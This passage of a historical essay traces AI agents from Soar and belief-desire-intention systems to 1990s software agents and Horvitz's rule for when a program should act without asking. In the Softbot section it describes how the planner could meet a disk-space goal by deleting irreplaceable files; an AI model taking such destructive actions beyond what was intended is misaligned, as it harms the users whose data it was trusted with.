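R1-Soar chose its own steps toward a goal, but it was still a tool. Its operators changed a computer's description in working memory, and it produced a configuration for people to use. This task did not require the program to observe the effects of its actions on the outside world, so being a tool did not limit it here.

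In a paper submitted in May 1989, Rosenbloom and colleagues describe a perceptual-motor interface as one of the most recent additions to Soar. Together with the 1987 list, this dates the change to the late 1980s. In the interface, each sense has a place in working memory where it can add information, and each motor system has a place from which it takes commands.

The subtraction experiments, which used an earlier version of Soar without this interface, show one way acting outside the computer is harder. Once Soar had learned chunks for an early version of the procedure, it wrote all the digits and borrowing marks at once. Working memory allowed this, but a person writing with a pencil couldn't do it. Rosenbloom and colleagues called the result "not very realistic motor behavior" and turned off chunking for the subgoals that involved writing.

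With the new interface, the team connected Soar to a camera and a Puma industrial robot arm. This system, Robo-Soar, solved simple problems with blocks by looking ahead, carrying out the actions and checking where the blocks ended up. When it failed to pick up a triangular prism, it could recover and learn to avoid repeating the failure. Robo-Soar was thus an agent in the full sense, though its developers still considered their work on robotics "very much in its infancy". Separate software reduced the camera image to the blocks' positions, orientations and identifying features before Soar's decision cycle began, a weakness Rodney Brooks would have found familiar.

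Soar's decision cycle needed only modest changes to run an agent. According to the manual, a program can solve the block-stacking problem "in its head", with rules that update the record of which block is on which, or it can send commands to an outside simulator that reports the new positions. In both cases, the program proposes and selects operators. This supports Jaan Tallinn's view that a loop is easy to add to a system that can already choose good actions, although Robo-Soar also needed software for its camera and arm.

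Soar's developers wanted a system capable of general intelligence and had already named contact with the outside world as a missing part of it. As with Shakey, the agent was part of the plan from early on, so Soar is weaker evidence that techniques develop into agents without anyone intending it.

### Simulated pilots

The best-known Soar agent, TacAir-Soar, was a set of rules for controlling aircraft in military simulations. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1992 under a DARPA programme called Synthetic Theater of War. Many simulated forces of the time were only semi-automated, so a human operator still had to make some of their decisions. TacAir-Soar was supposed to behave like a human pilot without this help, and in 1997 it flew simulated aircraft in the programme's large exercise, STOW-97.

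*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999), written by the system's developers, reports that it could execute most of the missions that the US military flew in fixed-wing aircraft. The system pursued several levels of goals in real time, kept track of the situation around the aircraft, communicated with humans and other simulated pilots, and accepted new orders during a flight. Accepting new orders requires more than a fixed plan, because a pilot given a new target halfway through a mission has to start from its present position with whatever fuel and weapons it has left.

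These claims describe the range of missions the system could fly, not how well it flew them. By the mid-1990s TacAir-Soar had taken part in simulated combat against expert human pilots, but under constrained conditions. A simulator can supply another aircraft's position as numbers, so a program can fly there without interpreting camera images. Even so, TacAir-Soar, unlike R1-Soar, had a practical reason to be an agent. Opponents in an air battle react to what a pilot does, and having a human operator approve each manoeuvre would remove much of the benefit of automating the pilot.

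### A theory of the mind

Newell's wish for a unified theory of cognition gave him another reason to add perception and action to Soar. He thought psychology and its neighbouring fields had produced too many small theories, each explaining one regularity in behaviour without having to fit with the others. One theory might predict how long it takes to move a pointer to a target, while another might explain why people misread certain sentences. A single mind produces all these behaviours, so he wanted one theory that could account for them together.

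Lehman and colleagues describe Soar as a candidate for such a theory and summarise its structure in a formula:

BEHAVIOR = ARCHITECTURE × CONTENT

The architecture is whatever different kinds of thinking have in common, such as the decision cycle and chunking, and the content is knowledge of a particular task. One test of the theory is whether models of different abilities can work together inside the same architecture. For instance, researchers combined a Soar model of language with one of visual attention to simulate a NASA test director preparing a Space Shuttle launch. The model of language had to change because it was designed to understand and produce sentences in isolation, and the test director had to do so while attending to other things.

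People perceive and act, so a model of the whole mind will have an agent loop even if nobody needs an agent for practical work. ACT-R, the other long-lived cognitive architecture, is an example. The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues developed it from earlier theories of memory and skill. After it gained perceptual and motor modules, its models could read a simulated computer screen and press keys, much like a volunteer in a psychology experiment. When a key press changed the display, the model could respond to the change, which gave ACT-R the same agent loop as Soar.

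Laird writes that ACT-R emphasises cognitive modelling and connections to brain structures, whereas work on Soar has focused mainly on AI agents. An ACT-R model succeeds if it makes the same mistakes as a human volunteer, even though such mistakes may cause a simulated pilot to fail its mission. ACT-R's developers gave it the form of an agent because they wanted to explain more of human behaviour, with little influence from competition with tools.

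These aims also help explain why cognitive architectures remained largely a research tradition. Someone has to write the rules for each new task, and chunking can only recombine knowledge that the system already has or obtains from outside. For a company that needs one task done, a specialised program is often cheaper. Soar's developers gained more from covering many tasks than from perfecting one. In 1987 Laird and colleagues left several of their programs as small demonstrations because developing them further "has not seemed profitable". Two years later, Rosenbloom and colleagues wrote that a serious test of an architecture requires a long commitment from a large research group, much of it spent reproducing known results. Military simulation was an exception, and the company Soar Technology started in order to bring TacAir-Soar and a related system for helicopters into military use.

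Both architectures were still in use in 2022, when Laird described them as the two oldest and most widely used of their kind. By then Soar was at version 9.6 and available as free open-source software. It had gained reinforcement learning, a memory for general facts, another for past experiences, and a system for reasoning about images and space. Researchers had used it in robots, computer games and large simulations. Soar had no automatic way to add facts to its general memory, so the program still had to store them through deliberate actions.

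The similarities among Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma led researchers to propose a Common Model of Cognition, an abstract description of what a humanlike mind requires. But the three were not developed independently. Soar's memory for facts uses a retrieval method from ACT-R, and Rosenbloom, who helped create Soar, also worked on Sigma.

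## Belief-desire-intention agents

On every pass through its decision cycle, Soar withdraws proposals whose conditions no longer hold. These checks take little computation, but working out a new course of action can take so long that the situation changes in the meantime. An agent with limited time therefore has to commit to some decisions and not reconsider them for a while. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman studied how people do this, and computer scientists used his account to build a family of programs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

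Bratman argued that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how people behave once they have decided what to do. He treated an intention as a separate state of mind that settles one question, raises further questions about how to carry out the decision, and rules out conflicting options. Suppose a woman has to be in another city tomorrow and could go by train or plane. While she merely wants to take the train, her desire is one consideration among several. Once she intends to take it, she stops comparing, looks up the timetable and turns down a dinner invitation that would make her miss the departure. She would reconsider if the drivers went on strike, but she doesn't reopen the question every hour.

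In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack applied this account to designing programs. As Pollack explains in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, their agent ignores new options that conflict with its current plans, unless one looks important enough to trigger an override.

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) uses air traffic control to illustrate the problem of choosing actions while conditions change. The wind may change while a program is computing the order for aircraft to land, or afterward. A program that used decision theory to select the action with the best expected result would have to recalculate after each change, and might spend its time calculating instead of acting. A conventional program would carry out the original order to the end, even if some aircraft could no longer keep to it. As a compromise, Rao and Georgeff's program stores its current course of action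 and reconsiders it only in certain circumstances.

A BDI agent keeps three kinds of data. Its beliefs describe the likely state of the world, its desires are objectives that may conflict with one another, and its intentions are the courses of action it has adopted. These psychological terms do not imply that the program has a mind, since a belief can be as simple as a database entry.

### The interpreter loop

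Rao and Georgeff's interpreter repeats seven steps:

1. Read the queue of recent events and list the options they give rise to.
2. Select some of these options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, carry it out.
5. Add any new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has achieved.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

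In the theory behind the loop, each possible state of the environment, such as a particular wind speed, is a separate "world" containing a tree of the actions open to the agent. The agent's beliefs are the worlds it considers possible. For an approaching aircraft, the desires are the flight paths that arrive at the right time, and the intentions are the best of those, judged for instance by fuel consumption. A program that reasoned with the full logic would need proofs that no computer can be guaranteed to complete.

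Rao and Georgeff therefore simplified it. In the practical version, beliefs are plain facts about the present, and the options come from a library of plans that programmers write in advance. Each plan has a trigger, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. When a plan sets a subgoal, the interpreter looks for another plan to achieve it and places that plan on top of the first, so an intention is a stack of unfinished plans.

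The table shows a small example from the air-traffic system OASIS. The first plan comes from *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992), and the other two simplify the paper's description of how the system deals with a late aircraft.

| Plan | Trigger | Condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check progress | Aircraft reaches a checkpoint | The agent has an estimated time and a tolerance | Calculate the delay; if it exceeds the tolerance, set the subgoal of correcting it |
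| Cancel slowdown | Subgoal of correcting a delay | Normal speed would recover the lost time | Recommend normal speed |
| Request new time | Subgoal of correcting a delay | Normal speed would not be enough | Ask for a later landing time |

Aircraft N intends to land at 01:03. To arrive then, it is due to descend at 280 knots instead of the normal 300, which adds one minute. It passes a radio beacon at 00:51, a minute later than predicted. Suppose the tolerance for such delays is half a minute.

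The arrival at the beacon enters the event queue and triggers "check progress". No other plan matches, so the agent adopts this one and calculates a delay of one minute. The delay exceeds the tolerance, so the plan sets a subgoal to correct it, and this subgoal enters the queue as a new event. On the next pass, two plans have the right trigger, but only the condition for "cancel slowdown" holds. The agent puts that plan on the stack and recommends a descent at 300 knots. "Cancel slowdown" and "check progress" are then complete, so the agent drops them but keeps the intention to land at 01:03.

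If N had been four minutes late, it could not have landed at 01:03. The agent would have dropped that intention and requested a later time, and the aircraft behind N would have needed a later time too.

When no part of a stored plan fitted the situation, Shakey's executive program could call STRIPS to make a new plan. The simplified BDI interpreter can combine plans from its library in new ways, but if nothing in the library matches an event, it generates no options.

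### Bold and cautious agents

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three strategies for how long an agent should keep an intention. A blindly committed agent rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops an intention when it believes the goal has been achieved or has become impossible. An open-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer has the desire behind it. If an airline decided to send a Sydney-bound flight to another airport, an open-minded agent would stop trying to land it at Sydney, whereas a single-minded agent would keep trying as long as it believed a landing there was possible.

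The part of OASIS that ordered the landings was single-minded, meaning that it kept its schedule until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not trigger a new schedule, although decision theory would have required one.

Researchers compared degrees of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles while tiles, holes and obstacles appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette designed it to test how agents divide their time between reasoning and acting, and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed relative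 to the agent. Textbooks usually report that bold agents tended to do better in slowly changing worlds, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering, and that cautious agents tended to do better in rapidly changing worlds, because they noticed sooner when a plan had become hopeless or a better opportunity had appeared.

Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where tiles and holes had matching shapes and the agent also had to refuel. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate. The gap was small in slow worlds, grew as the world changed faster, and then shrank. It was not statistically significant at either extreme, because scores varied widely in the slowest world and both agents failed at nearly everything in the fastest.

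Pollack attributed this pattern to two opposing effects. Faster change increases the harm from time spent reasoning, which favours commitment, but it also increases the harm from each missed opportunity. In her experiment the second effect never outweighed the first, possibly because her design let important options override the agent's plans, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to them. Both sets of experiments support the idea that committing to a plan can improve an agent's performance, although the best degree of commitment depends on the environment.

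An agent can also make this choice as it runs. In 2001 Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had the agent compare the estimated value of deliberating, *Û*(*d*), with the value of the next action in its plan, *U*(*a*). It deliberates only if

*Û*(*d*) − *U*(*a*) > 0

where *Û*(*d*) already takes into account the time that deliberating would use up. They report that this agent outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld. To make the estimate, however, it had to know in advance how likely various changes in the environment were, an assumption that they acknowledged was demanding.

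### Diagnosing faults on the Space Shuttle

Georgeff and Amy Lansky developed one of the first working BDI systems, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), in the 1980s at SRI, where Shakey had been built. It had a database of beliefs, a set of goals, a plan library and a structure that held its intentions. Its plans could set goals to achieve a condition, test for it or wait until it became true. Some plans dealt with the system's own reasoning, such as how to choose between plans when several applied.

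In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, three sets of small thrusters, one in the nose and two at the rear, that control the spacecraft's orientation. If something went wrong, astronauts followed malfunction procedures that NASA had written. These procedures were already much like PRS plans, because each described what to do in a certain situation and left some details to work out at the time.

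Georgeff and Ingrand's examples of malfunctions included faulty sensors, leaks, failed thrusters and several alarms at once. With multiple alarms, finishing one procedure before looking at the next could be dangerous, so PRS had to be able to suspend an intention and take up a more urgent one. PRS relied on procedures that experts had written for recognisable kinds of fault, whereas Remote Agent's diagnosis program worked from a model of the hardware.

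There is no sign that PRS ever handled a malfunction during a shuttle flight. A separate NASA project, *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, aimed to evaluate PRS on procedures for the shuttle's robot arm and assess its potential for the then-planned Space Station Freedom. This suggests that NASA was seriously interested in PRS, but it doesn't show that crews ever relied on it.

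### OASIS at Sydney airport

The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute built OASIS with the country's Civil Aviation Authority to help Sydney airport's Flow Director, the controller who decided the landing order and asked pilots to change speed, alter their route or circle in a holding pattern. In good weather, as many as 60 aircraft an hour could land on two intersecting runways, while some other runway combinations allowed only 12.

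OASIS assigned one agent to each approaching aircraft. Five other agents coordinated the system, ordered the landings, checked that aircraft would stay far enough apart, modelled the wind and communicated with the Flow Director. Ljungberg and Lucas illustrate the ordering with three aircraft whose preferred landing times are 01:01, 01:02 and 01:03, on a runway that needs three minutes between landings. If the first lands at 01:01, the other two land two and four minutes late, a total delay of six minutes. OASIS recommends that the first speed up and land at 01:00. The others can then land at 01:03 and 01:06, reducing the total delay to four minutes.

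The aircraft agents then suggested how to meet these times, such as by flying more slowly or taking a longer route, and the Flow Director selected an instruction for the pilot. The agents only planned and monitored the flights, although Rao and Georgeff describe them as responsible for flying the aircraft. OASIS therefore had most of an agent loop, but by design, people made the final choice and carried it out. A product description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, presents the controller's freedom to give other instructions as a way to avoid the inflexibility of fully automated systems.

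In 1992 OASIS ran only in simulation, where it handled realistic peak traffic of 65 aircraft over three and a half hours. By 1995 it was receiving live radar data at Sydney in a trial alongside the existing procedures. According to the product description, the prototype successfully completed its operational tests in April 1995, but the description gives no figures for delays or for how often controllers took its advice. The institute planned to release a commercial version, HORIZON, in late 1997. It is unclear whether any airport used it.

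Rao and Georgeff also list telecommunications networks, business processes and air-combat modelling among the large applications of PRS and its successor, dMARS. They do not say which were in routine use. The strongest evidence of practical benefit comes from air combat, where developers replaced FORTRAN rules for simulated pilots with BDI plans. This cut the time needed to change tactics in the simulation from two months to less than a day.

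### Programming with beliefs and commitments

In *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), Yoav Shoham proposed basing programming languages on this vocabulary. He treated agents as a special kind of object, the self-contained unit of data and procedures in object-oriented programming. An agent's data consisted of beliefs, abilities and commitments, and agents exchanged standard types of message, such as informing and requesting.

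Shoham's experimental language, AGENT-0, used rules that specified when an agent should take on a commitment. If the agent received a message requesting an action and its beliefs met a rule's condition, it committed to performing the action at a certain time. On each cycle, the interpreter read new messages, updated the agent's beliefs and commitments, and carried out any commitments that were due. AGENT-0 did not plan, so a programmer had to break larger tasks into actions.

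Shoham objected to mental vocabulary only where a simpler explanation was available, so his remark about the cooperative light switch does not count against his own proposal. In a system with dozens of interacting programs, understanding what one program "believes" and has "promised" may be easier than tracing every variable.

Anand Rao's AgentSpeak(L), from 1996, brought the language closer to the practical BDI interpreter. In the notation of Jason, a later interpreter for an extended version, the decision to correct a late aircraft could look like this:

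```
+reached(Aircraft, Beacon, Time)
    : expected(Aircraft, Beacon, Est) & Time > Est + 0.5
    <- !correct_delay(Aircraft, Time - Est).
```

The first line is the trigger, a new belief that the aircraft has reached a beacon. The second is the condition, with times in minutes, and the third sets the goal of correcting the delay. Other plans determine how to achieve that goal. A programmer can add a plan for storms without rewriting the one that detects the delay.

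### Why most software did without BDI

Despite these languages and trials, BDI agents remained mainly a research subject. In the late 1990s, BDI researchers were still asking what it would take for ordinary software engineers to use the model. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues write in *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) that before language models, people often considered agents and multi-agent systems a niche or "exotic" area.

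One obstacle was the plan library. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, note that in most BDI systems the plans are fixed sequences of actions that the agent doesn't compute itself. Someone has to anticipate each kind of situation and write a response. Bădică and colleagues identify the effort of collecting expert knowledge as the main limit on older knowledge-based systems, and BDI agents with hand-written plans face much the same difficulty. The standard interpreter also doesn't learn, so an agent will retry a plan that has repeatedly failed in the same situation unless a programmer changes something.

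Rao and Georgeff answered that developers could begin with plans for the most important situations and add more specific ones as they tested the system. The air-combat project supports this, although it compares BDI plans with FORTRAN rules in a single application, and the figures come from researchers who promoted the approach. Where experts have already written procedures, as on the shuttle, much of the work of writing plans is done. Agiollo and Omicini also cite arguments that BDI programs are easier to understand and verify, which matters more for control-room software than for most office software.

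The other obstacle was that conventional software was often good enough. When Ljungberg and Lucas described OASIS in 1992, controllers at Frankfurt and at Orly, near Paris, were already using conventional sequencing programs called COMPAS and MAESTRO. OASIS offered more, since both programs handled only one runway and COMPAS did not monitor aircraft after setting their order. But MAESTRO did monitor their progress, without BDI machinery. Even in OASIS, conventional code estimated the arrival times, and the landing order came from a search method based on A*, the route-finding algorithm from the Shakey project. FlightGlobal reported that Airservices Australia, the authority's successor, later used a scheduling tool called Maestro at Sydney. The tool was apparently a descendant of the French program. Its use shows that the airport could manage its arrivals without BDI agents, though not that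 Maestro beat OASIS in a direct comparison.

Like the builders of Shakey and Soar, BDI researchers set out to build agents, so their work only weakly supports the idea that techniques turn into agents. Their design at Sydney could have acted by itself, but they used it to advise a person.

Recent work tries to remove the dependence on hand-written knowledge. Agiollo and Omicini survey systems that use machine learning in one or more parts of a BDI agent, and report that dozens of new frameworks appear each year. A neural network might turn camera images into beliefs, while a language model might propose options or write a plan when the library has none. This makes the agent more flexible, but a plan the model has just written lacks the checking that made the old libraries attractive.

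Many developers of language-model agents leave out the BDI structure. Agiollo and Omicini call this trend "eliminativism" and argue that it weakens the engineering of complex systems, though they accept that it may do no harm in simple ones with few agents. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) gives a more specific reason to revisit BDI, crediting its intentions with keeping agents from drifting away from the goal or replanning endlessly during long tasks. Hybrids of BDI and language models exist, but Fan and Lan found none that combined lasting intentions, rules for reconsidering them and the ability to change methods during a task. They propose testing this combination but do not claim that it would improve performance.

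## The software agents of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, several research groups began building agents to use a computer on a person's behalf, sending documents, sorting mail, arranging meetings or finding things online. People could already do these jobs with commands, menus and windows, so an agent had to save them enough trouble to justify giving up a tool that worked.

Researchers used the word "agent" loosely. In *Intelligent Agents on the Internet*, Etzioni and Weld (1995) compared some agents to a backseat driver who makes suggestions at every turn, and others to a taxi driver. A program that only makes suggestions leaves every action to the user, so it is a tool rather than an agent, even if it offers advice unasked.

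### A planner at the command line

In *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (1994), Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, describe the Internet Softbot (short for "software robot"). It grew out of a project that Etzioni started in 1991. Like present computer-use agents, it worked with software written for people, but it typed commands instead of using a screen and mouse. Commands that moved files or sent mail took the place of a robot's motors, and commands that looked things up took the place of its sensors.

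In his 1993 article *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni answered Rodney Brooks's case for physical robots. He and Weld thought that software spared researchers the cost and trouble of hardware but, unlike a simulation, was a real environment that people depended on.

The softbot's core technique was a planner that treated each command as an operator with preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS had treated Shakey's movements. Etzioni and Weld illustrate it with the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The user fills in a form, and the softbot turns it into a logical goal:

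∀*d* [memo(*d*) ∧ subject(*d*, "budget") ∧ ¬contains(*d*, "draft") → delivered(*d*, *m*)]

In words, every memo about the budget that does not contain the word "draft" must reach person *m*. The softbot then gets from the goal to commands roughly as follows:

1. It has to find out who *m* is. It may have only one Mitchell at CMU on record, but there could be others, so it runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which lists them all. If there are several, it asks the user to choose.
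2. It looks for an action that delivers a document. E-mail would do, but it requires an address.
3. One source of addresses is a service called `netfind`, which needs a first name, a last name and either a city or an institution. The softbot has these, so it runs `netfind` and reads the result.
4. It chooses a suitable format, such as PostScript for a memo with figures, and mails the documents.

STRIPS could plan every step in advance because each operator's description gave the result of the action. The description of `netfind` gave only the kind of result, a user name and a machine, so the softbot had to run the command to get the actual address. Some of its actions therefore served only to collect information that later actions needed. For example, to find the address of a researcher whose institution it did not know, the softbot would first search bibliographic databases for one of his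 technical reports, take the institution from the report, and pass it to `netfind`. If a service was down, the softbot tried another method.

The softbot also could not treat missing information as false, the way many databases do. But after running `finger`, it recorded that its list of Mitchells at CMU was complete, so it would not have to check again. If the user had left out "CMU", searching the internet for every Mitchell would have taken a great deal of work. The softbot estimated how much work such searches would take before starting them, and asked the user for more detail when the estimate was high.

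Etzioni and Weld discuss how the softbot could go wrong, but give no figures for how often it succeeded. A proof guaranteed that any plan their planner produced would achieve the goal if the descriptions of the commands were correct, but it did not cover side effects. For example, if told to reduce disk use below 90%, the softbot could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. Etzioni and Weld wanted it to refuse destructive changes, tidy up after itself, limit its use of valuable resources and block human actions with unintended consequences. They had not yet implemented these ideas in 1994.

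Somebody also had to write a logical description of every new service before the softbot could use it. One of the agent's specialised successors, MetaCrawler, was a much narrower tool that sent a query to several search engines and combined their results into a list.

### Agents that learn by watching

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, wanted to build agents without writing their knowledge by hand. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes an agent that learns to imitate a person by watching them use a mail or calendar program. The method can work only if the person's behaviour is repetitive. If everyone repeats the same behaviour, programmers may do better to build it in from the start.

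Each time the user acts, the agent stores the situation and the action. For a mail message, the situation includes the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the stored situations most like it, for example the closest five. Features that have predicted the user's actions well in the past count for more in this comparison. Each action among the five gets a score, which is the sum of 1/*d* over the situations where the user took that action, *d* being the distance from the new message. The agent predicts the action with the highest score, then calculates its confidence:

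confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) / (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of situations compared, and *n* is the number within a set maximum distance. Of these *n* situations, *n*₁ led to the predicted action and *n*₂ to some other action. The distances to the closest situation of each kind are *d*₁ and *d*₂. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose all five situations are within the maximum distance. The user saved four of those messages in the same folder, the closest at distance 0.4, and deleted the fifth, at distance 0.5. The agent predicts "save" with confidence 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. If the user had saved three and deleted two, with the same closest distances, the confidence would be about 0.47.

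The user sets two confidence thresholds for each action. When its confidence is above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report that the user can inspect. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.75, it would save the message by itself in the first case and only suggest saving it in the second. Maes and Kozierok advised higher do-it thresholds for actions that are hard to reverse. A confidence value of 0.8 does not mean that the agent is right 80% of the time, so users had to learn from experience where to set the thresholds.

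Maes and Kozierok tested seven calendar agents on several months' worth of meeting problems. All seven learned to make mostly correct predictions, and they assigned high confidence to most of the correct ones and low confidence to almost all of the wrong ones. But the users were simulated, and the researchers expected the agents to learn more slowly from real people, who are less consistent.

Maes's widely read 1994 article, *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, extended the approach to filtering news and choosing books and music. The agents could also get advice from other users' agents, according to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article. In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, Maes said she was convinced that agents were "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world and that better interfaces would not be enough. She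 expected her mail system to become a product within about two years.

### Shneiderman and Maes debate control

Ben Shneiderman, who led the University of Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory, disagreed with this programme. In 1982 he coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can undo the action. He and Maes debated the two approaches at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

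Shneiderman argued mainly that people can take responsibility for what a computer does only if they understand it, can predict it and feel in control of it. He said that operators of aircraft and nuclear plants tend to switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they can't predict, even when these might help in an emergency. He also thought designers underrated human eyesight. His laboratory had plotted 4,700 young offenders' cases on one screen, by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and users could see immediately that many cases had taken longer. They also noticed odd lines of dots, which turned out to be groups of people arrested together in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

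Maes's best argument was that people run out of time and attention however good their tools are. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she still wouldn't repair it herself. The cases Shneiderman displayed came from an orderly database, and his users were professionals, but the Web was disorganised and changed constantly, and many of its users had little training. Maes thought these users would have to delegate some tasks, as a busy manager does, and accept less control over the details.

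Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and agreed that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods "below the table", as long as what the user saw remained predictable. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes answered that she had deliberately chosen problems where mistakes did little harm, such as recommending an uninteresting web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. This restriction made her position easier to defend, but it excluded much of the work that people would most like to delegate.

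### What became of the products

General Magic, which began as a project inside Apple, had perhaps the most ambitious commercial plan. Its programming language, Telescript, let a program pause, move over a network to another computer with its data, and continue running there. A user's agent could visit an electronic marketplace, look for something and return with the result. Telescript's designer, James White, told Pen-Based Computing that he wanted people to be able to log off with some sense that the network was still working for them. GUIdebook's *Just like magic?*, an article from the time of the launch, lists Apple, AT&T, Motorola, Philips and Sony among the company's partners.

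AT&T built the first Telescript network, PersonaLink. In April 1996, *AT&T May Drop PersonaLink* reported that General Magic had warned regulators that AT&T might abandon the network because companies and individuals were turning to the internet, and AT&T did close it. *Back to the Future*, by a former participant writing as spellboundproductions, adds that General Magic's handheld devices did not sell and that other manufacturers did not adopt Telescript. This is little evidence of whether people wanted agents, because few had the chance to use one. A Telescript agent could visit only computers that ran Telescript, while anyone with a browser could read a web page.

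Microsoft put its assistants in front of far more people. By 1997, Shneiderman was describing Bob, Microsoft's interface with cartoon helpers, as a failed product. Office 97 introduced the Office Assistant, usually a talking paper clip, which watched what people did and offered help, for example when they seemed to be writing a letter. Many users found the interruptions irritating. Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007. Because the Assistant mostly gave advice, its failure shows that people disliked badly timed suggestions, not that they would reject a program that did the work for them.

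Firefly, a company that Maes co-founded, recommended music and films by comparing its users' tastes. Shneiderman said he could not find the word "agent" in the site's description of itself. Maes replied that an agent was tracking each user's preferences in the background. But users still chose what to watch or listen to. Online shops later made such recommendations a standard feature. Most people came to rely on browsers and search engines to manage the complexity that Maes had thought only agents could handle.

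### When to act without asking

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tried to combine the two approaches. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes Lookout, a program that read the e-mail message a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check.

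To set the boundaries, Horvitz gave a value, or utility, *u* to each of four outcomes:

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | *u*(*A*, *G*) | *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) |
| Program does not act | *u*(¬*A*, *G*) | *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the program should act when its expected utility is higher than that of doing nothing:

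*p* *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) > *p* *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *p*) *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

Only the differences within each column matter. Let *a* = *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*) be the gain from a correct action, and *b* = *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) the loss from a wrong one. The condition becomes *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

The same rule applies if *p* is the probability that the program will do the job correctly. Suppose a correct action saves the user 5 minutes and a wrong one takes 45 minutes to repair. The program should act only if *p* is above 45/50, or 90%. At exactly 90%, the nine successes in every ten attempts save 45 minutes, and the one failure takes 45 minutes to repair. If a mistake takes 495 minutes to repair, about a working day, the threshold is 495/500, or 99%.

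Horvitz noted that the threshold rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more from inaction. Lookout also reduced the harm from its mistakes. If it could not identify the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

Acting alone is harder to justify when the program can ask the user first. Suppose a question takes *c* minutes of the user's time and always gets a correct answer. The expected gain from asking is then *pa* − *c*, so asking beats doing nothing when *p* > *c*/*a*, and acting beats asking only when *p* > 1 − *c*/*b*. If *c* is half a minute, *a* is 5 minutes and *b* is 45, the program should ask when *p* is between 10% and about 98.9%, and act alone only above that. An assistant that interrupts too often asks even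 when *p* is below 10%, where a half-minute question takes more time than it saves on average.

This arithmetic may explain why unreliable agents lost to tools. A tool shows a person a suggestion or a list of results before anything happens, so a wrong answer usually wastes only the time it takes to reject it. An agent's mistake has already taken effect by the time the person sees it. Mistakes are also more likely in long tasks. If a task has ten steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and the agent cannot recover from errors, the task succeeds only about 90% of the time. A user who doesn't trust the agent has to check its work, which uses up part of the five minutes it was supposed to save.

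This explanation is an inference. Horvitz did not propose his rule to explain why agents failed, and neither the softbot nor the Media Laboratory's tests produced the error rates and costs needed to check the explanation. It also doesn't fit every case. Telescript depended on devices and a network that too few people used, and the softbot needed an expert to describe each new service.

The rule does predict that people would accept agents whose mistakes cost little. At the 1997 debate, Maes described Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9 and keep trying for two months. The agent could therefore sell for at most $3 below the asking price. Maes's group had tried Kasbah with 200 people. eBay's automatic bidding limits the possible loss in a similar way. It raises a buyer's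 offer in small steps up to a maximum the buyer has set, and it became an ordinary part of the site.

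## Deep reinforcement-learning agents

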